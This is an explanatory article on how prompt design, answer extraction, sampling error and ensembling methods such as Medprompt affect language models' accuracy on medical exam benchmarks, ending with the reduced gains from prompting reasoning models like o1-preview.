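# How Prompt Design Changes the Scores of Language Models on Medical Questions

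## What a medical benchmark score measures and where the prompt enters

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, respond to text with text. To test how well a model handles medicine, researchers usually give it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and calculate its accuracy, the share it answers correctly. Announcements and rankings report this score.

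A model receives each question as part of a prompt, which is all the text it gets for that question, including instructions, worked examples and the required answer format. The choice of prompt can change the score a great deal. In *MedCalc-Bench*, Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's model GPT-4 on 1,047 medical calculations with three prompts. It scored 20.8% when asked for the answer alone, 37.9% when asked to work step by step first, and 50.9% when the prompt also contained one solved example of the same calculation. The model and the questions were the same each time, and any of these figures could be reported as "GPT-4's score".

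### The question sets

Most published medical scores come from a small number of sets.

- MedQA holds questions from medical licensing exams. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, gathered them from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and work in English generally uses the 1,273 American test questions. A typical one describes a patient in a long paragraph and offers four options. The builders deleted one wrong option from each American question, so guessing pays slightly better than in the original.
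- MedMCQA is much larger and its questions are much shorter, about 13 words on average. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, collected 193,155 four-option questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests. Published scores usually refer to a development set of 4,183.
- PubMedQA asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe". Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, took research papers with a question as their title and cut the conclusion from the abstract, so that the model has to infer the answer from the results. The test set has 500 questions. Always answering "yes" would score about 55%, and a single human annotator scored 78%.
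- MMLU is a general test of 57 subjects, six of them medical or close to it (anatomy, medical genetics and college biology are examples). Those six hold 1,089 four-option questions, by the count in *SEMA-RAG* (2026).
- HEAD-QA draws on the Spanish exams for specialist healthcare posts, which cover nursing, pharmacy and psychology as well as medicine. The original, *HEAD-QA* (2019) by Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, had 6,765 questions. Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025), in *HEAD-QA v2*, extended it to 12,751, with four or five options each.
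- MedCalc-Bench, the set in the GPT-4 example, supplies a patient note and asks for the value that one of 55 standard clinical calculators would return, such as a kidney function estimate. Formula results must fall within 5% of the reference. Point scores and dates must match exactly.
- HealthBench, from OpenAI, has no options to pick from. It consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and physicians wrote a checklist (a rubric) for judging the reply to each one, with 48,562 criteria in all. A criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, as TechRound describes, and another language model applies the checklist to give each conversation a score between 0 and 1.

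HealthBench exists partly because the best models have little room left to improve on the exam sets. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah of Stanford welcomed it as a step beyond these "saturated QA benchmarks".

The exam sets also contain faulty questions. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and had a practising physician read samples from four of the benchmarks. Some MedQA questions refer to a photograph or a heart tracing that the dataset does not include. One MedMCQA question offers the options "A", "B", "C" and "D" with no answer text. A model can only guess at these questions, whatever the prompt.

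### One question, from dataset to score

Jin and colleagues give an example MedQA question about a 27-year-old man who has had painful urination for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex on a recent trip. His urine contains white blood cells, and the culture is negative. The correct answer for the most likely cause is chlamydia. The dataset stores this question as one row containing the text, four options and the letter of the correct option.

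A patient with the same problem might type:

> It's hurt to pee for three days, never had this before. I had unprotected sex once on holiday. What could it be?

This is a plain prompt, the question as an ordinary user would ask it, with little or no added instruction.

A benchmark builder instead writes a template, a text with gaps that software fills from each row of the dataset. Stanford CRFM's *MedHELM*, a collection of medical benchmarks with the software to run them, keeps the template in one file and the questions in another, so that a change of one line in the template alters the prompt for every question. Filled in and shortened, the result might be:

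> Answer the following multiple-choice question. Reply with the letter of the correct option only.
>
> A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. [History, examination and urine results.] What is the most likely cause?
>
> (A) Chlamydia trachomatis (B) Systemic lupus erythematosus (C) Mycobacterium tuberculosis (D) Treponema pallidum

This template is zero-shot, meaning it contains no solved examples. A few-shot prompt places a few solved questions before the real one to show the model the task and the expected format. For instance, Correa-Guillén and colleagues used three fixed examples adapted from American licensing questions.

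An optimised prompt is one that experts design, or an automatic search finds, in order to raise the score. It may be a whole procedure with several model calls:

> [Five solved questions about similar patients, each with its reasoning written out]
>
> [The question about the 27-year-old man, with the four options in random order]
>
> Work through the case step by step, then finish with "Therefore, the answer is" and a letter.
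>
> [The software sends all of this five times, reshuffles the options each time, and keeps the most frequent answer.]

This sketch follows Medprompt, a procedure that Nori, Lee and colleagues built for GPT-4 in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). It combines few-shot examples with chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and ensembling, which means asking the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer. Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before answering without being told to, so for these models the step-by-step line in the prompt is at least partly redundant.

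The versions differ in information as well as style. The patient's message omits the urine results and the list of four candidates, so a model that does worse on it may be missing facts rather than having trouble with informal wording. The optimised prompt adds five solved cases. A score change attributed to "prompting" may therefore come from the wording or from the information provided.

The model settings come next. The temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, so at a high temperature the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A token limit caps the length of the reply (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some models have an adjustable reasoning effort, and some can run code. Warner and colleagues used the settings each model's developer recommends, which seems fair but means that the settings differ between the ranked models.

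The model then writes its reply, and the evaluator turns it into a gradable answer, such as "B", a step called answer extraction. Even GPT-5.1, one of the strongest models in Warner and colleagues' tests, sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. Their software therefore tries a series of rules in order. It looks first for a lone letter, then for one at the start of the answer text, then for one near a phrase like "the answer is", then for one near the end of the reply with no "not" or "incorrect" beside it, and finally for the wording of the correct option. A reply that gives the wrong letter followed by the right disease counts as wrong. Stricter rules reject more right answers. An example configuration from Stanford CRFM limits the reply to one token and requires it to match "Yes" or "No" exactly, so a model that begins "The patient has" gets no credit. According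 to Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), some models often scored poorly because they ignored format instructions or declined to answer sensitive questions.

Correa-Guillén and colleagues also used a method that avoids extraction. For each option, they computed the probability that the model assigns to the option's text as a continuation of the question. If the option has *m* tokens with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₘ, its value is the geometric mean (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₘ)^(1/*m*), which keeps a long option from losing merely because it is long. The option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. This method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, and it measures something slightly different because the model never writes a reply or any reasoning.

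The last step is grading. A multiple-choice answer gets one point if it matches the letter in the dataset and none otherwise, and accuracy is the average over all questions. For HealthBench, the grader is a model with its own prompt. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader, while Warner and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-5 mini, so their HealthBench scores and OpenAI's come from different graders.

### Accuracy belongs to a combination

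Each of these steps can change the result, so an accuracy figure describes the combination of model, prompt, settings, answer extraction and question set, not the model alone.

Evaluators usually address this by using a fixed prompt, which is the same for every model in a comparison. This removes one source of unfairness, but the outcome can still depend on which prompt they choose. In Khandekar and colleagues' calculation tests, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 70B tied at 20.8% when prompted for the answer alone. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 led 50.9% to 39.5%.

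Scores on MedCalc-Bench can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) added the calculator's formula or scoring rules to the prompt, which raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Extra instructions on how to work through the problem added only another half a point. Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that the benchmark mostly tests formula recall and exact arithmetic, not clinical reasoning. That seems right for the standard prompt, which means that the score reflects different abilities depending on the prompt.

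The test setup affected scores even there. With no formula in the prompt, the newer GLM-4.7 scored only 36.0% on a 275-question subsample, well below its predecessor. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that the older model was running Python code for the arithmetic unnoticed, because both models had access to Python but ran through different software. The question set was not stable either. The audit found more than 20 errors in the code that produced the reference answers, including a misspelled variable name that removed the liver disease points from every patient with liver disease. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) cites such audits as a reason to use one fixed dataset version and one answer format throughout an evaluation.

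Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or score change when only the prompt changes. Warner and colleagues measured the effect of one harmless-looking change, reordering the answer options. On M-ARC, a set of 100 unusual clinical questions, the best and worst runs of xAI's Grok 4 were 11 points apart when the order varied and 2 points apart when it stayed the same. For GPT-5.1, the gaps were 5 and 3 points. The repeat runs with a fixed order make this result convincing because they show how much of the gap is ordinary randomness.

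### Points, percentages and chance

The same improvement can sound very different depending on how it is reported. On MedQA, Nori and colleagues compared GPT-4 under Medprompt, which scored 90.2%, with Google's medically trained Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5%. The difference is 3.7 percentage points, or a relative increase of 4.3% (3.7 / 86.5). It is also a 27% reduction in errors, the figure in the paper's abstract, because the share of wrong answers fell from 13.5% to 9.8%. All three figures are correct, but the same gain in points gives a larger error reduction when the starting score is closer to 100%. Adding 3.7 points to GPT-4's 20.8% in medical calculation would remove less than 5% of the errors.

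Then there is luck. A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its builders could have asked, and another sample of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the 95% interval reaches about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) either side of the score. At 90% on MedQA's 1,273 questions that is 1.6 points each way. At 70% on Medbullets, a set of 308 questions in the style of the American licensing exam, it is about 5 points. The size of the set does most of the work, as the margins for a score of 80% show:

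| Question set | Scored questions | 95% margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HEAD-QA v2 | 12,751 | ±0.7 points |
| MedMCQA (development set) | 4,183 | ±1.2 points |
| MedQA (American test set) | 1,273 | ±2.2 points |
| MMLU (six medical subjects) | 1,089 | ±2.4 points |
| MedCalc-Bench | 1,047 | ±2.4 points |
| PubMedQA | 500 | ±3.5 points |
| Medbullets | 308 | ±4.5 points |

A two-point gain from a new prompt is worth taking seriously on MedMCQA but could easily be noise on Medbullets. The confidence interval accounts only for the chance selection of questions, not for faulty reference answers or the choice of prompt. The choice of prompt is often the larger source of uncertainty. GPT-4's score of 50.9% in medical calculation has a margin of 3 points, but changing the prompt moved it by 30 points.

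When two prompts are tested on the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which prompt is better. Suppose a new prompt corrects 60 MedQA answers but gets 13 wrong that the old prompt got right. The net gain is 47 questions, or 3.7 points, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. If it corrects 150 and loses 103, the gain is still 3.7 points, but the margin grows to about 2.4. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two percentage scores alone.

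The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. A rewording that corrects 100 MedQA answers and makes 100 correct ones wrong leaves accuracy unchanged, but the flip rate is at least 16%.

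## How expert-optimised prompts raise scores: the Medprompt pipeline

Most of the evidence that better prompts make language models better at medicine comes from exam questions, and much of it appeared between 2022 and 2024. The best-known result is GPT-4's score of 90.2% on MedQA with Medprompt. Earlier results were much less clear-cut.

### The first attempts

In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) report experiments they began in July 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. Their first model was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. They compared two zero-shot prompts. The direct prompt ended with "The answer is", so the model only had to add a letter. The chain-of-thought version took two calls. The first prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote its reasoning. The second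 call sent that reasoning back with "Therefore the answer is" at the end.

The step-by-step prompts helped little. On MedQA, InstructGPT scored 46.0% with the direct prompt and an average of 46.1% over five step-by-step wordings. Asking for reasoning lowered the score from 44.0% to 40.4% on MedMCQA and from 73.2% to 59.9% on PubMedQA. The team tried 30 wordings, and medical ones such as "Let's think step by step like a medical expert" did not clearly score higher than the plain one.

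Combining answers helped more. A majority vote over six prompts reached 50.0% on MedQA, and a vote over twelve, half of them with Wikipedia passages added, reached 53.1%. In late 2022 the team moved to Codex, a related OpenAI model trained on code, which accepted longer prompts. They put five solved questions with written-out reasoning before each test question, sampled 100 answers and took the most frequent. Codex scored 60.2%, about three questions above the 60% pass mark. The margin of error is 2.7 points either way, so it is fairer to say that Codex scored roughly at the pass mark than that it passed.

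*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* reports similar results from Google's researchers for Flan-PaLM, a general model about three times the size of Codex. Solved examples with reasoning written by a panel of clinicians did no better than plain question-and-answer examples on MedQA, MedMCQA or PubMedQA. Sampling 11 reasoned answers and taking a vote then raised the MedQA score by more than 7 points but lowered the PubMedQA score. The model's best score on MedQA was 67.6%.

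*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) added a second stage, ensemble refinement, for Med-PaLM 2. The model first writes 11 reasoned answers to a question. The software then puts all 11 into the prompt, asks the model 33 times for an improved answer, and takes the most frequent result, for a total of 44 calls per question. On MedQA, the model scored 79.7% with five plain examples, 83.7% with reasoning and a vote, and 85.4% with ensemble refinement.

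The 44-call procedure did not raise scores on every test. On PubMedQA it scored 75.0%, while five plain examples scored 79.2%. Plain examples also scored higher on the professional medicine part of MMLU, 95.2% to 92.3%. Singhal and colleagues then searched for a better PubMedQA prompt on separate development questions and got 81.8%. Their "best" column therefore lists the result of whichever method did best on each set, and the 86.5% they report for MedQA comes from a variant fine-tuned (trained further) on MedQA questions alone.

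### How Medprompt works

By 2023 many researchers assumed that top medical scores required medical training of this kind. Nori and colleagues, a team mostly from Microsoft, tested how well GPT-4, a general model, could do with prompting alone. They wanted a method that was cheap to run and didn't require clinicians to write anything.

Medprompt has a preparation phase, which happens once, and an answering phase, which happens for every test question.

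1. The software takes the benchmark's training questions, a separate set with known answers (10,178 of them for MedQA), and computes an embedding for each one. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. GPT-4 works through each training question in writing and finishes with "Therefore, the answer is" and a letter.
3. The software checks the letter against the known answer. If they match, it stores the question, embedding, reasoning and answer. If they differ, it throws the question away.
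4. When a test question arrives, the software computes its embedding and finds the five stored questions closest to it.
5. It builds a prompt from those five questions, each with its reasoning and answer, followed by the test question with its options in random order.
6. GPT-4 writes its reasoning and picks an option. The software repeats this five times, with a new order of options each time.
7. The most frequent answer wins.

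"Closest" in step 4 means having the smallest distance, which for two embeddings *u* and *v* is 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖). This distance depends only on the angle between the embeddings. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a distance of 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) would have a distance of 1. A small distance should mean a similar patient or topic.

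The check in step 3 lets the method work without clinicians. GPT-4 sometimes invents facts, and nobody reads the thousands of explanations it writes. Instead, the method discards any explanation whose answer doesn't match the known one, on the assumption that its reasoning is not worth copying. Bad reasoning can still reach the right answer, and on a four-option question a pure guess would pass a quarter of the time.

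Shuffling in step 6 addresses models' tendency to favour some positions in a list. Liévin and colleagues had found that InstructGPT picked option D too often, whatever the question. If GPT-4 favours one letter when it is unsure, a new order on each run spreads that bias over different diseases, and the vote mostly cancels it. Nori and colleagues add that shuffling makes the five lines of reasoning more varied, which tends to make a vote more useful.

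Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to be the final one, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model picks the right option on a certain question 60% of the time and one particular wrong option the rest of the time, and the runs are independent. The majority of five runs is then right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting therefore helps overall only when the model's most frequent answer is right on more than half of the questions.

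Medprompt uses only the answer with the most votes, but the size of the majority can also help show how likely that answer is to be correct. Google's researchers sampled 41 answers per MedQA question from Flan-PaLM and withheld an answer whenever the samples disagreed too much. When they withheld answers to 45% of the questions, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%, compared with the model's best score of 67.6% on the full set.

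### One question through the pipeline

Nori and colleagues print one training question in full. A 22-year-old marathon runner has pain in the right ribs on long runs, and the examination shows a problem with breathing out at ribs 4 and 5. The task is to choose the muscle that would be most useful in correcting the problem from four options: anterior scalene, latissimus dorsi, pectoralis minor and quadratus lumborum.

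The clinician's two-sentence explanation, written for Google's models, is that only the pectoralis minor, of the muscles listed, attaches to the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4's longer explanation starts with the internal intercostal, the main muscle for breathing out, which is not on the list. The rest of its explanation is that the pectoralis minor starts at the relevant ribs and can pull them down when the shoulder blade is fixed. GPT-4's answer is correct, so the question and its reasoning go into the store.

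Now take the MedQA question about the 27-year-old man with painful urination, and suppose that it is the test question. The marathon runner's embedding is far from his, so that example stays in the store. The five nearest are more likely to be about urinary symptoms or sexually transmitted infections. The software places them in the prompt with their reasoning and adds the new question. Five runs might go like this (the outcomes are invented for illustration):

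| Run | Order of options A to D | Letter chosen | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis, syphilis | A | chlamydia |
| 2 | syphilis, chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis | B | chlamydia |
| 3 | tuberculosis, lupus, syphilis, chlamydia | C | syphilis |
| 4 | lupus, syphilis, chlamydia, tuberculosis | C | chlamydia |
| 5 | chlamydia, tuberculosis, syphilis, lupus | A | chlamydia |

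The software has to translate each letter back into a disease before it counts the votes. Chlamydia, the correct answer, then wins four to one, whereas counting by letter would leave A and C tied with two votes each.

### What GPT-4 gained

Nori and colleagues compared Medprompt with GPT-4 scores that some of them had published in March 2023, shortly after the model's release. The prompts for those earlier scores included five fixed examples without reasoning. Nori and colleagues used the same method on every question set, whereas the Med-PaLM 2 column below shows the best score from several methods for each set.

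| Question set | Questions | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-4, Medprompt | Gain (points) | Med-PaLM 2, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 81.4% | 90.2% | 8.8 | 86.5% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 72.4% | 79.1% | 6.7 | 72.3% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 75.2% | 82.0% | 6.8 | 81.8% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 265 | 86.4% | 95.8% | 9.4 | 88.7% |
| MMLU medical genetics | 100 | 92.0% | 98.0% | 6.0 | 92.0% |
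| MMLU anatomy | 135 | 80.0% | 89.6% | 9.6 | 84.4% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 272 | 93.8% | 95.2% | 1.4 | 95.2% |
| MMLU college biology | 144 | 95.1% | 97.9% | 2.8 | 95.8% |
| MMLU college medicine | 173 | 76.9% | 89.0% | 12.1 | 83.2% |

On MedQA, wrong answers fell by 47%, from 18.6% of questions (about 237) to 9.8% (about 125). This gain and most of the others are too large to be due to chance, though the smallest, on professional medicine, amounts to about four questions.

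Medprompt tied with Med-PaLM 2 on professional medicine, although the paper states that Medprompt led on every dataset. On PubMedQA it led by 0.2 points, which is one question out of 500.

A larger complication is that the two GPT-4 columns come from different models. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 81.4% belongs to the original GPT-4 release and that Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023. Some of the 8.8 points may therefore come from the newer model. We can estimate how much from a breakdown in *The Power of Prompting*, a Microsoft post that accompanied the 2023 paper. The zero-shot score in the breakdown is 81.7%, compared with 78.9% for the original release, and the score with randomly chosen examples and no reasoning is 83.9%, compared with 81.4%. If the newer model produced all the figures in the breakdown, as seems likely,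 then Medprompt gains 6.3 points over ordinary few-shot prompting and cuts errors by 39%. That gain is still large, but it is about 2.5 points smaller than in the headline comparison.

Singhal and colleagues also report that GPT-4-base, an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, scored 86.1% on MedQA with five plain examples. The released model scored nearly 5 points lower on the same kind of prompt. Part of Medprompt's gain may have come from recovering ability that chat training had made harder to reach, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

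### Which parts did the work

An ablation is an experiment that adds or removes the parts of a method one at a time to see what each contributes. Microsoft gives these steps for MedQA:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Gain over the row above | Extra questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (zero-shot) | 81.7% | | |
| Plus five random examples | 83.9% | 2.2 points | 28 |
| Plus GPT-4's reasoning in the examples | 87.3% | 3.4 points | 43 |
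| Similar examples instead of random ones | 88.4% | 1.1 points | 14 |
| Plus a vote over five shuffled runs | 90.2% | 1.8 points | 23 |

In their paper, Nori and colleagues credit chain-of-thought with 3.4 points, and few-shot examples and shuffled voting with 2.2 points each. They don't explain why the figure for voting differs from the 1.8 points in the steps above. With either figure, chain-of-thought contributes the most, and no single part accounts for half of the gain.

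The credit each technique gets also depends on the order in which the techniques are added, because each row shows what a technique adds to the ones already in place. Voting, for instance, might add less to answers given without reasoning, since the runs would vary less. Shapley values, a method from game theory, would divide the credit more fairly by averaging each technique's contribution over every possible order. Three techniques have six possible orders and require running eight different prompts, and each further technique doubles the number of prompts. Nori and colleagues did not calculate Shapley values because of the extra runs, and describe their figures as reasonable approximations.

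Choosing similar examples added the least of any step, a net gain of 14 questions, and that gain may be due to chance. By the paired comparison described earlier, it can be distinguished from chance only if switching to similar examples changed the result on no more than about 50 questions. The published figures do not include that count, but more than 50 changes would be unsurprising with 1,273 questions and some randomness in every run. Enlarging the pipeline to 20 examples and 11 runs raised the score to 90.6%, about five more questions.

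A separate test compared reasoning written by clinicians with reasoning written by GPT-4. Using the same five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the reasoning clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2 and 86.9% with its own. Nori and colleagues suggest that the model's longer, more detailed explanations suit it better, or that the clinicians' explanations contain assumptions that don't hold for every question. In the ablation, random examples with no reasoning gave 83.9%, so the clinicians' reasoning seems to have added nothing. That agrees with what Google's researchers saw on Flan-PaLM.

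The clinicians wrote explanations a colleague would find sufficient. A short explanation in an example probably leads the model to write a short one of its own, which may make its answers less accurate because it works through the question in writing. The result therefore does not show that GPT-4 reasons better than clinicians.

Nothing in the pipeline is specific to medicine, either, and it works about as well on multiple-choice exams in other subjects. Nori and colleagues tested it on six other MMLU subjects, including law, accounting and electrical engineering, and on two sets of nursing exam questions. It raised scores by an average of 7.3 points over a zero-shot prompt, compared with 7.1 on the medical sets.

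### The held-out check

Designing a prompt by trial and error risks fitting it to the test questions. If a team tried twenty prompts on MedQA, each with a true accuracy of 80% and with unrelated errors, the best one would score about 2 points above its true accuracy through luck. Real prompts tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller, but the best prompt's score is still biased upward.

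Nori and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside a random 20% of every question set before they began. They did not look at these "eyes-off" questions or run prompts on them until the design was final. Across the nine sets, Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions used during design and 91.3% on the unseen ones, and it scored higher on the unseen questions in six of the nine sets.

This is good evidence against the worry that the designers had tuned the prompt to quirks of the questions they could see. A large effect of this kind would have lowered the scores on unseen questions, but they rose slightly. A small effect is still possible, because the unseen part of MedQA has only about 255 questions, which gives a margin of error of nearly 4 points.

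The check cannot detect whether the questions were in GPT-4's original training data. Both parts come from the same public datasets, so any overlap with the training data would have inflated both scores equally. In earlier work, the team tested for memorised questions and found no sign of any. GPT-4 also did similarly well on licensing questions behind a paywall. The team accepts that neither result is conclusive.

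Singhal and colleagues at Google could check more directly because they had the training text of their own model. They found that it contained 12 of the 1,273 MedQA questions (0.9%), 21% of the MedMCQA questions and 48 of the 100 in medical genetics. Med-PaLM 2 usually scored a little higher on these questions than on the rest, but the difference was statistically significant only on MedMCQA (75.0% against 70.5%). This is mildly reassuring about exam sets in general, but outsiders can't repeat the check for GPT-4.

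The pipeline itself could also leak answers. If the training questions include near copies of the test questions, step 4 will find them and put their answers in the prompt, and a held-out split drawn from the same test set will not reveal the leak. Any such effect on MedQA is limited, since choosing similar examples added only 1.1 points over random ones in the ablation.

### What the method needs

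Medprompt needs things that someone typing into a chat window does not have: thousands of solved questions of the same kind, a database of embeddings, and software that sends each question five times and counts the answers. It also needs a list of answer options to shuffle, and no such list exists when a patient asks why it hurts to pee or a doctor sees an undiagnosed patient.

Nori and colleagues suggest two ways of adapting the vote to free-text answers. The software could choose the answer whose embedding is closest to all the others, or it could show the model all the answers and ask for the best. They tested neither. They also warn against reading the exam results as evidence that the method would be valuable in medical practice.

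Medprompt costs about ten times as much to run as a few-shot prompt, though the total is modest for an institution. In the 2024 follow-up, GPT-4o, a later and cheaper model, answered all 1,273 MedQA questions. With a few-shot prompt, it scored roughly 88% and the run cost about $5 (0.4 cents a question). With Medprompt, it scored roughly 92% and the run cost about $50 (4 cents a question). By then the reasoning model o1-preview was scoring 96.0% with a plain prompt.

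### Open models

GPT-4 is a closed model, so its strong results did not show whether the method works on models anyone can download. *OpenMedLM* (Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues, 2024) applied much the same steps to Yi 34B, a general-purpose open model from the Chinese company 01.AI with 34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model scored 58.4% on MedQA zero-shot, 61.5% with random examples, 66.6% with reasoning added, 69.5% with similar examples and 72.6% with a vote over five shuffled runs.

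Yi gained 14.2 points in total, compared with 8.5 for GPT-4 over the same steps, and the reasoning step again added the most. But Yi had more room to improve, and the pipeline removed 34% of its errors, compared with 46% of GPT-4's. Whether the weaker model benefited more therefore depends on whether the benefit is measured in points gained or in the share of errors removed.

Not every step raised the score. On a selection of medical questions from MMLU, adding reasoning to the random examples lowered Yi's score from 77.3% to 75.2%. Switching to examples similar to the question raised it to 78.7%, and adding the vote raised it to 81.6%. If Maharjan and colleagues had stopped after the second step, they would have concluded that reasoning lowers scores on this set.

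Some of the gain probably has little to do with medicine. On PubMedQA, Yi 34B and Meta's Llama 2 70B both scored 53.4% zero-shot, slightly less than a program that always answers "yes" would get, so both were probably giving the same answer to nearly every question. Yi ended at 77.3%, but the examples may have helped mainly by showing the models what the task was.

The paper's subtitle says that prompt engineering "can out-perform fine-tuning". The evidence is that Yi 34B with the full pipeline beat Meditron 70B, an open model with extra medical training, by 72.6% to 70.2% on MedQA. But Meditron is built on Llama 2 70B, an older general model than Yi, so this comparison mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of a better starting model. Maharjan and colleagues also ran the pipeline on plain Llama 2 70B, which is a cleaner test. Prompting raised its MedQA score from 46.4% to 67.2%,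 still 3 points behind Meditron, which had simpler prompts. Meditron was also ahead on the other three sets, so medical training raised scores more than prompting did for the same underlying model. For someone choosing a model to download in early 2024, a newer general model with a good prompt was still the better choice on three of the four sets.

The result is a little less "open" than it sounds, for two reasons. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning in the examples, so Yi was imitating the reasoning of a much stronger model. The team also tried several wordings of their instructions and kept what scored best, and they report no held-out check like Medprompt's.

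*The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) applies the pipeline without GPT-4. The Aloe team had an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, write the reasoning for a store of 192,084 examples from the MedQA and MedMCQA training sets. They then used five similar examples and 20 shuffled runs per question. Their own medically trained 70-billion-parameter model rose from 79.73% to 86.88% on MedQA, which cut its errors by 35%, and their smaller models gained more points. Fine-tuning and prompting can evidently be combined, since the 70-billion-parameter model was already fine-tuned and still gained 7 points from prompting.

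In a small replication, the examples lowered scores instead of raising them. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous conference submission, tested the parts of Medprompt on Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a single graphics card. Five bare examples lowered its MedQA score from 47.39% to 41.66%. An instruction to think step by step, with no examples, gave 64.03%, and adding five similar examples with reasoning lowered that to 61.30%. On a subset of 500 questions, a vote over shuffled options added 2 points, which is only ten questions.

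If this result holds up, the most elaborate part of the pipeline hinders small models, and one sentence in the prompt produces most of the gain. The size of that gain is doubtful, however. The Aloe team measured the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B at 63.71% on MedQA in a test that asks only for a letter, with no reasoning. The 47.39% starting point is therefore suspiciously low, and much of the apparent 17-point gain may come from a zero-shot prompt or answer-extraction rule that lowered the baseline score.

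## Models trained to reason and the shrinking gain from prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting added more to GPT-4's MedQA score than any other part of Medprompt. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model that doesn't need such a prompt. Elaborate prompts should therefore help such a model less, and most tests have found that they do. The reason is harder to establish. The model may already be doing what the prompt asks for, its score may be too close to the maximum to rise much, or the questions may have been in its training data.

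### From the prompt into training

A chain-of-thought prompt helps without changing the model. A language model works from all the text so far, so its final answer can build on the steps already written.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, to train o1-preview to write out reasoning steps. In outline, the model attempts a problem many times, writing out its reasoning each time. The training software rewards the better attempts, for example those that end in the right answer, and adjusts the model's parameters to make similar reasoning more likely. After enough problems, the model reasons this way by default.

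OpenAI's o1-preview reasons in hidden text that the user pays for, so it works through the case even when a prompt asks for only a letter. OpenAI's 2024 guidance for developers advised against chain-of-thought prompts for o1 and warned that too much added context can lower performance, as Nori and colleagues note in their 2024 follow-up, *From Medprompt to o1*.

### o1-preview and the Medprompt techniques

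In that follow-up, they gave o1-preview a plain prompt with one sentence introducing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, followed by the question and its options. They report that it scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 Turbo with the full Medprompt pipeline. o1-preview also led on seven of the other eight question sets, though on three of those by only one or two questions.

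The exception was the clinical knowledge part of MMLU, where Medprompt was ahead by 95.8% to 93.6%. That gap is about six questions out of 265 and could easily be chance. On an official practice set for Step 3, the last part of the American licensing exam, all three models scored about the same with plain prompts: 80.7% for o1-preview, 80.6% for GPT-4o and 81.3% for the original GPT-4.

The 96.0%, however, comes from a vote over 15 runs of o1-preview. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*, a post by the same team, labels the headline figures in a chart as ensemble scores and reports 94.9% for a single plain prompt. That is still 4.7 points above Medprompt on GPT-4 Turbo and about 3 points above Medprompt on the newer GPT-4o.

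The post also gives the effect of each technique on o1-preview, in points above or below the single plain prompt:

| Prompt | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU (medical) | Japanese exam, 2024 | US licensing sample exam | US licensing self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 94.9% | 81.4% | 94.6% | 95.6% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Five random examples | −1.4 | 0.0 | −1.1 | +1.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
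| Five similar examples | −2.2 | +1.2 | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Tailored task description | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.4 | +1.6 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Vote over 5 runs | +0.7 | +1.3 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Vote over 15 runs | +1.1 | +2.0 | +0.6 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| Tailored description and 15 runs | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.4 | +2.5 | +0.9 | +1.4 |

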